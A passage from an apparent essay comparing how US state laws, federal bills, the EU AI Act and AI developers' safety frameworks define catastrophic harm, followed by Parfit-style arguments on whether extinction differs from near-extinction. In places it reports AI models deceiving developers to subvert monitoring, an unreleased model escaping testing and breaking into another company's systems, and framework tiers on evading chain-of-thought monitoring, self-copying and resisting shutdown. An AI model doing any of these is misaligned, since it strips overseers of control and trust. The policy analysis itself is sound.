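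For someone worried about extinction, one advantage of SB 53's low threshold is that it doesn't require anyone to explain how AI would kill everyone, which critics of the 2023 statement complained nobody had done. It is enough that a model evading control could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Any sudden takeover that ended in extinction would pass that threshold early on.

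The disadvantage is that the law adds no requirements as the harm grows beyond the threshold. The findings say that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the law allows a company to set several tiers of thresholds in its own safety framework. But neither passage requires anyone to treat human extinction as worse than 51 deaths, so each company's policy determines how much worse it considers extinction.

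### What the threshold triggers

In California, the definition determines what a company has to write about, but meeting it does not make a model illegal. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These internal assessments matter especially for loss of control, because a model can cause problems inside a company before any customer has used it.

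Reporting an incident has its own, lower thresholds. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Incident | Harm needed before the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury; one person is enough |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
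| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury; one person is enough |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The last of these is the most interesting for anyone who puts extinction first, because a model that deceives its overseers could be an early sign of loss of control. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The figure of 50 still matters, because the developer has to judge whether the deception makes a disaster of that size materially more likely. According to the law firm Clark Hill, Illinois also requires developers to report such deception.

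An AI agent could therefore leave its test environment and break into another company's computers, as happened in the summer of 2026, without the incident being reportable. If the agent injures nobody, does less than $1 billion in damage and does not deceive its developer, the incident fits none of the four categories. Such incidents may still be the best available warning of more serious ones.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours for its reports. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer. The penalty applies to developers that fail to publish required documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks,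 or that make false statements. Victims of a disaster would have to seek compensation under other laws.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer need updating. This review can lead to a new computing power threshold, but it doesn't have to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois has gone further than California on checking companies' work by becoming the first state to require audits by independent third parties.

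### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no casualty threshold for its most capable models. It defines systemic risk by a model's reach, or by its effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and in either case the harm must be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws.

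Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An incident counts as serious if it leads to even a single death or to a serious infringement of fundamental rights. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help companies comply. It lists four systemic risks for them to assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies are also asked to consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Irreversibility is closer than any casualty figure to the reason people give for treating extinction and permanent disempowerment separately from other catastrophes. A lasting loss of control could qualify as a systemic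 risk in the EU even if nobody died.

This breadth makes the standard vague. Two companies could agree about what their models can do and still disagree about whether the effect on "society as a whole" is significant. A company in California can at least ask whether a scenario would injure 51 people, although the probability may be very hard to estimate.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Federal lawmakers have started from California's thresholds. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Large developers would have had to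 hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July.

The figures attracted little public anger until October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill used these figures to limit when the government could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended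 the model.

Some critics objected to the number itself. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the draft let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life. Taken literally, this is unfair, because the test concerned an imminent risk and a court could have acted before anyone died. Any law that sets a severity threshold has to choose a level, and California's law contains the same numbers.

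But a threshold that is low enough for disclosure rules can be far too high for a power to block models. SB 53 uses the 50-person threshold to decide when a company must assess and disclose a risk, and few people would call that too low. Anthropic's draft used the same number to limit when the government could use its new power to stop a model. If officials had proof that a model was about to help someone kill 40 people and cause less than $1 billion in damage, the draft would not have let them block it.

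The burden of proof made this worse. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

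Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. He added that the threshold would not protect companies from liability or limit the government's other tools. He compared the proposed blocking power to courts' ability to act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible and could include a permanent loss of control. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

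Mowshowitz's objection is a version of the argument from finality, and it applies more to the word "imminent" than to the threshold of 50 casualties. An imminent biological attack may leave signs, such as a suspect's equipment purchases. A gradual loss of control might not look imminent until it was too late to reverse, so changing the casualty threshold would do little to help. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with useful provisions on containment failures and on AI systems that automate AI research, which he considers an improvement on FRONTIER. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws.

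| Law or bill | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Amended before passage |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Amended after signature |
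| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In effect from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No sum | In effect |
| FRONTIER Act, June 2026 draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Led to a bill in July |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50, and imminent | More than $1 billion | Under revision since October 2026 |

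By December, the debate in Congress had moved from the size of the harm to the government's powers. Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models, including before the companies use them internally.

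The SAFE AI Act grew out of an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under one provision, the government could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues explain that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Hubinger fears that such research will lead to superintelligence, so the provision addresses a possible cause of extinction without requiring a casualty estimate. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

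### Where extinction appears

Politicians and campaigners mention extinction more readily when arguing for a law than when drafting one. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote of having heard for years about "the existential threat to humankind". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding standards, independent audits and the preservation of state laws. These measures would be just as useful against a mass-casualty attack. In July 2026 Congressman Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement, introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. His office presented the bill as a response to "catastrophic harm" in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted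 Lieu, 2026).

SB 53 never uses the word extinction, and there are ordinary legal reasons to leave it out. A regulator can investigate a company after an incident that injured 60 people, but nobody could enforce a law after an extinction. The lower threshold also avoids the court disputes that an extinction-only rule would invite over whether a given model could kill everyone, a question on which leading researchers disagree.

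One American statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It covers threats from emerging technologies as well as natural ones. The act requires federal officials to assess these risks and plan for them, but it places no duties on AI developers.

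## How AI developers define severe harm

State laws leave developers to decide how much more seriously to treat extinction than 51 deaths. The leading developers use published policies, usually called safety frameworks, to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has one. OpenAI's frameworks deserve the closest look because the company has defined severe harm in three ways since 2023 and now uses two of those definitions at once.

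### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI (2023) published its first framework in December of that year, about half a year after Altman signed the extinction statement. The framework covered "catastrophic risk", which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". OpenAI included existential risk in this definition but did not specify a number for "many".

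The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 would qualify. The definition no longer mentions existential risk, though an event that killed everyone would still meet it. OpenAI said it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work dealt with lesser harms.

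OpenAI's 2025 definition sets a higher threshold for economic damage than for casualties. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage belongs in the top level, but a few thousand deaths falls far short of it. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the definition's ratio is $100 million per casualty, five times the ratio in California's law.

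The new definition was part of the reason OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023 persuasion had been one of four categories of dangerous ability, and its highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to do much of the work of resisting manipulation, but he did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". He has a point, particularly about disempowerment. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might help someone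 take permanent control of a country without killing anyone, and a definition based on deaths and economic damage is poorly suited to covering that.

The third definition, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Most of this wording comes from California's SB 53, but SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries toward its threshold of more than 50 people, while OpenAI mentions only fatalities. The Tokyo subway attack would probably meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's, because most of the people it seriously injured survived. The difference may matter little in practice, because the word "including" means other severe harms can count under OpenAI's definition, and a company's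 wording cannot narrow a statute.

### Why OpenAI keeps both figures

OpenAI wrote the 2026 document to comply with the law. It serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the safety policy that the EU's code of practice calls for. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where the company's practices go beyond the law. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to follow the company's changing practice. The Preparedness Framework also applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, whereas the legal definitions depend on that.

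This is a reasonable division of labour. A legislature needs a figure that a regulator can apply to every company, and a company may want to concentrate its scarcest staff on something worse. But whether or not OpenAI intended it, the arrangement probably makes promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework harder for California to enforce. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its published framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer framework for this purpose.

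In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework is more permissive in this respect, although its casualty figure is lower. Its mitigation rules contain no automatic halt. The test is whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, given the scale and probability of harm, and the rules give no number for "acceptable".

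### From a number of deaths to an ability

OpenAI works backwards from severe harm to the capabilities it tests for, because no test can count the people a model would kill. Its staff describe a route by which a model could contribute to severe harm, identify what stops people from taking that route today, and set a capability threshold at the point where a model would remove that obstacle.

The obstacle to making biological weapons is expertise. A terrorist group may want to release a known pathogen but have nobody who can grow it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model therefore reaches High, the lower of two thresholds, if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. The fixed date keeps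 a new model from looking harmless just because the previous one was nearly as helpful.

OpenAI reserves its higher threshold, Critical, for abilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert design a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top class.

| Threshold in the 2025 framework | Ability | Harm OpenAI expects | Main requirement |
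|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps a novice make a known threat | More frequent biological or chemical terrorism | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Self-improvement, High | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Faster AI research; a sign that investment in safety must already be well advanced | Strong security |
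| Self-improvement, Critical | Automates AI research fully | New risks that outpace oversight, including to human control | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |

Unlike California's requirements, OpenAI's increase with the potential harm. A model that might help kill millions must meet a stricter standard than one that might help kill thousands. OpenAI has no higher level for extinction, so a pathogen that could kill five million people falls in the same level as one that could kill everyone.

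The tests measure the ability only indirectly. OpenAI first runs quick automated tests, with pass marks set in advance, and then consults experts and commissions slower outside studies. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may later find better ways of getting the model to perform. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's top management then decides.

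The weak step in this reasoning is the one from the number of deaths to the ability. In describing the High threshold, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many attacks a novice with a model's help would carry out, or how many people each would kill. The Frontier Governance Framework shows how little the number affects the thresholds. Its tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, even though OpenAI lowered the figure behind them at least fortyfold, from thousands of casualties to 50 deaths.

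There may be a good reason for this. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so someone who can use one to kill 50 people can perhaps kill thousands. The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, because the number of victims depends much more on how much of the substance the attacker can make and spread. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI already had thresholds it found workable and reused them when the law set a new number. If so, choosing 50 or 5,000 as the figure may change few decisions inside the company.

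### Thresholds for loss of control

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control contain no casualties at all. They describe how independently a model can work and how well it can hide what it is doing:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks, though below the level of an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up.
- At tier 2, it does roughly the work of a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).
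- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Unlike the thresholds for weapons, which specify a victim and a method of attack, these tiers are defined by a failure of oversight and leave open what would follow. A tier 3 model might do nothing harmful, cause an accident that killed 60 people, or take part in a permanent takeover. This is an advantage for anyone worried about extinction, because the tier applies before anyone has settled which of those outcomes is likely. But it leaves OpenAI without a casualty estimate for comparing a tier 3 model with a biological threat and deciding which needs more attention.

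Loss of control has a less secure place in the Preparedness Framework. An ability becomes a "tracked" category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria. It must have a plausible path to severe harm, be measurable, threaten harm of the required size, enable something that people could not have done with older tools, and cause damage that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI moved other abilities, such as a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, or sabotaging its own safeguards, to a list for further research, partly because it considered the accounts of how they would cause harm too immature. That is honest about the evidence, but requiring measurement favours the dangers of misuse, which are better understood.

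*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum soon after the 2025 version appeared, points out a related imbalance. At the High level, biological capability triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while self-improvement triggers only security controls. These controls mainly keep outsiders from stealing the model, so they don't address the risk from a model that already works inside the company and speeds up the development of its successors. The critique also calls biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", which makes sense only in comparison with something like an AI takeover, since such attacks might kill thousands. OpenAI went beyond the framework's minimum when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach High for self-improvement, by also strengthening its monitoring and checking the model's alignment.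 In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these steps but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it did so because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, appeared to be reaching the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, when the critical thresholds were still hypothetical.

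According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The 2025 framework also concentrates on requirements before release, and this model got out during testing. Neither cause involved the casualty figure, so lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 would not have helped. OpenAI's first remedies were therefore stricter isolation of its research systems and closer monitoring during training, and its August statement contains no new definition of severe harm.

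OpenAI did not seem to have published its rewritten framework by early December. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing version. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections for research, internal use and release, but it is an overview of practices, not a new edition of the framework. The clearest sign is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the November models, which is still organised by the 2025 categories and their High and Critical levels. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's own figure for severe harm is still thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

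In the meantime, the thresholds affected OpenAI's decisions without requiring anyone to estimate a death toll. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, citing both the breach and Astra's probable rating. It later released models rated Critical with stronger safeguards.

### Other developers

The other large developers have used a similar range of figures. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, which is close to OpenAI's 2025 figures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 was stricter, focusing on requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much like the draft of SB 53 then before California's legislature. Meta's Frontier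 AI Framework of February 2025 gave no number and referred to devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework influenced its own five criteria. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also gave no number and referred to severe harm.

| Developer and date | Casualties | Damage | Extinction or disempowerment in the definition? | Capability thresholds |
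|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, as existential risk | Four levels, from low to critical |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | No, but loss of control is a risk category | Three tiers, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
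| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No number | No sum | No | Critical capability levels, including for manipulation and AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | No number | No sum | No, but harm may be irreversible | High (no release) and critical (stop development) |
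| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | No | Maximum failure rates on tests such as refusing dangerous requests |

Companies revise these documents often, so the definitions in the last four may have changed since the dates shown. California's law has required large developers to address its 50-person threshold since January 2026, so OpenAI is probably not the only company using more than one figure.

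### The dispute over the word "catastrophic"

Some people who put extinction first object to the word "catastrophe" in these documents. They say that a bank losing $500 million is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and that using the same word for the end of humanity hides what the companies fear most. They have criticized Anthropic in particular, which in their view wrote constantly about catastrophe and hardly ever about extinction or disempowerment.

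Others in the same circles prefer the broader term because they don't have to win an argument about exactly how everyone would die, and because it avoids confusing extinction with existential catastrophes that leave survivors. OpenAI's reasons are more practical. It wants a category of harm that it can trace to a particular ability and measure, and since 2026 it has also needed one that matches the law. Extinction is hard to fit into such a category because people disagree about how it would happen.

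The complaint is partly right about OpenAI. The bank example fails because $500 million is below every sum in the company's definitions. But OpenAI named existential risk in its 2023 definition and in neither definition since, even though its models have become far more capable. The company is also vague outside its frameworks. Its *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and, in the same sentence, raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down. Few people would consider slowing a whole field to prevent 51 deaths, so OpenAI presumably meant something much larger than "catastrophic" conveys.

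The companies have made their fears public. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that humanity keeps control over its own future. They want to prevent disempowerment, though they don't use that word.

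Unlike public essays, however, the frameworks specify when an employee should halt a training run. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) warned against watering down the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to much weaker technology. Someone focused on extinction could now make the same objection to the frameworks, whose closest criterion to the finality of extinction is that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". An explosion that destroys a port in a second meets that criterion, even though the city can rebuild. The permanent loss of human control also meets it, and OpenAI requires nothing extra when the damage is permanent.

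## Is extinction different in kind from the death of nearly everyone?

OpenAI's framework puts a pathogen that could kill five million people at the same level as one that could kill everyone. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much worse it would be for everyone to die. The hardest version of this question compares extinction with the death of nearly everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit posed it in 1984, and most later writers have borrowed his version.

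### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. He was probably right, since the British Psychological Society describes a study using a similar case in which under a quarter of respondents chose the other difference. Parfit himself thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

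His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If those billion years were one day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take less than half a second.

Parfit expected two kinds of people to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would remove almost all of it. Others see little value in a mere sum but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they can expect the greatest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example of such an area was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

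Later writers widened the concern from extinction to existential catastrophes in general. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential risk prevention as global priority*, proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs. Like Bostrom, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as an existential catastrophe, so Parfit's 99% war qualifies under both definitions if the survivors never rebuild.

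### Counting the lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive. The 99% war would kill 8.2 billion of them and leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Killing the survivors too would add 83 million deaths. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, and Parfit was wrong to call the second difference greater.

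Now let V be the number of people who would live in the future if there were peace, and let r be the probability that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild and have that future after all. Extinction loses all of V. The 99% war loses it with probability 1 − r. The two differences are then:

- from peace to the 99% war: 8.2 billion deaths, plus (1 − r) × V;
- from the 99% war to extinction: 83 million deaths, plus r × V.

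The second is greater when (2r − 1) × V is more than 8.1 billion. This requires r to be above one half, a condition that Parfit's argument needs but that he did not state. If the survivors would probably not rebuild, the 99% war has already destroyed most of the expected future, and killing the last 1% destroys the rest.

Bostrom offered 10^16 lives as a conservative figure for V that ignores space settlement and minds running on computers. A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to that in a billion years. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's conclusion that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. At this V, preventing an attack that would certainly have killed 10,000 people is worth as much as lowering the probability of extinction by one in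 a trillion. Counting only people now alive, the equivalent reduction is about 1.2 in a million.

| r | V above which the second difference is greater | Extinction compared with the 99% war, if V is 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | About equally bad |
| 0.5 | None | 2 times as bad |
| 0.6 | 41 billion | 2.5 times as bad |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 10 times as bad |
| 0.99 | 8.3 billion | 100 times as bad |
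| 1 | 8.1 billion | 1.2 million times as bad |

The middle column ignores the time that rebuilding takes. A population of 83 million growing by 2% a year would take about 230 years to return to 8.3 billion, and the births missed in the meantime count toward the first difference. Allowing for this raises even the lowest threshold to tens of billions. That is only several centuries of births at today's rate of about 130 million a year, so Parfit's argument depends on a high r but would work with a future far shorter than his billion years.

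Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, asked whether standard models of population growth predict recovery. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with more land each have more children until the population recovers. In a second model, families aim for whatever size their society considers normal, and nothing pushes the population back up. In a third, the Barro-Becker model, parents respond to wages and the cost of raising children, and a loss of population can be permanent or even grow. If a war destroys factories, farmland and other resources in the same proportion as people, each survivor has as much to live on as before, and none of the three models predicts a recovery.

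If the world's population stayed at 83 million permanently, 99% of V would be lost, which has the same effect on the sum as an r of 0.01, and Parfit's ranking would be reversed. But Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution, since their result requires the causes of family size to stay much the same far into the future, which is a lot to assume. Humanity has already grown from only a few million people ten thousand years ago. A permanently smaller population would also matter less to someone who cares mainly about science and art, because a country the size of Germany can produce plenty of both.

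### Do people who may never exist count?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but didn't. On this view, nobody has missed out on that child's life, because the child doesn't exist. The same goes for all the people in V, so V drops out of the sum. Extinction is still a disaster because it kills everyone alive, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out, but it is only about 1% worse than the 99% war.

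*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's argument that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future births. The 99% war would also cause suffering and trauma, which its survivors would have to live with for decades.

The main difficulty for the strict version is that large decisions change who is born. If people ruin the climate, those alive in 300 years will be different individuals from those who would otherwise have existed, so none of them can say the decision made them worse off. Most people think that ruining the climate would wrong them anyway. A weaker version gives possible people some weight, but even a tiny weight adds up across so many lives. At a millionth of the weight of an actual person, Bostrom's 10^16 lives still count as 10 billion, roughly the number at which the two differences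 are equal if r is 0.9.

Adding up lives has its own problem, which Parfit described in the same book. Suppose that adding people with lives worth living always makes the world better, and that the world also improves when the worse-off half of a population gains more than the better-off half loses. Repeating these two steps implies that a world with an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one with a moderate number of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who rejects it can't always value populations by adding up lives, and so can't simply multiply 10^16 lives by a probability.

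*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives another reason for doubt. Imagine a hundred billion people living in peace, freedom and great happiness. By common sense, no better future would justify swapping this one for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of that better future. If so, value doesn't keep rising in proportion to the number of happy lives. The example suggests that the loss from extinction has a limit, though it hardly makes extinction trivial, since the risk of extinction is what makes the swap look mad.

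V may even be negative. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering, or who think humans do more harm than good to other species, may not consider early extinction bad. They could still dread a permanent tyranny, so they might reasonably support work to prevent disempowerment but consider work to prevent extinction a mistake.

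Discounting future lives because they are in the future also shrinks V. At 1% a year, all future births at today's rate count as only about 13 billion, and nine-tenths of that total falls within the 230 years that the survivors of the 99% war would need to rebuild. The first difference is then the larger one, whatever r is. But a death in a thousand years then counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a death today, merely because of its date. Economists have a better reason to discount future income, that richer people gain less from an extra dollar, but it doesn't apply to being alive.

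### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad gives future lives full weight but still doubts that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that humanity has to survive each century to reach the next. If every century of human life has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it would be worth 999.

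Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.1%. It raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in the first case and a twentieth of a point in the second, but the future beyond this century is so much shorter in the first case that the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth just one century. If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but by less than one might expect. With value growing linearly and a risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century.

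Four centuries at today's birth rate come to about 52 billion lives. In Parfit's comparison, ignoring the time needed for rebuilding, that makes extinction the greater step when r is above roughly 0.58, but at most about six times as great as the first step. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens Bostrom's enormous numbers more than Parfit's ranking.

It also assumes that the danger lasts. Many people who consider the present risk high expect it to fall sharply if humanity gets through the next century or two. Thorstad agrees that this would change the result. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, but if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, it is worth only a tenth of a century. In his analogy, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal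 to survive, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

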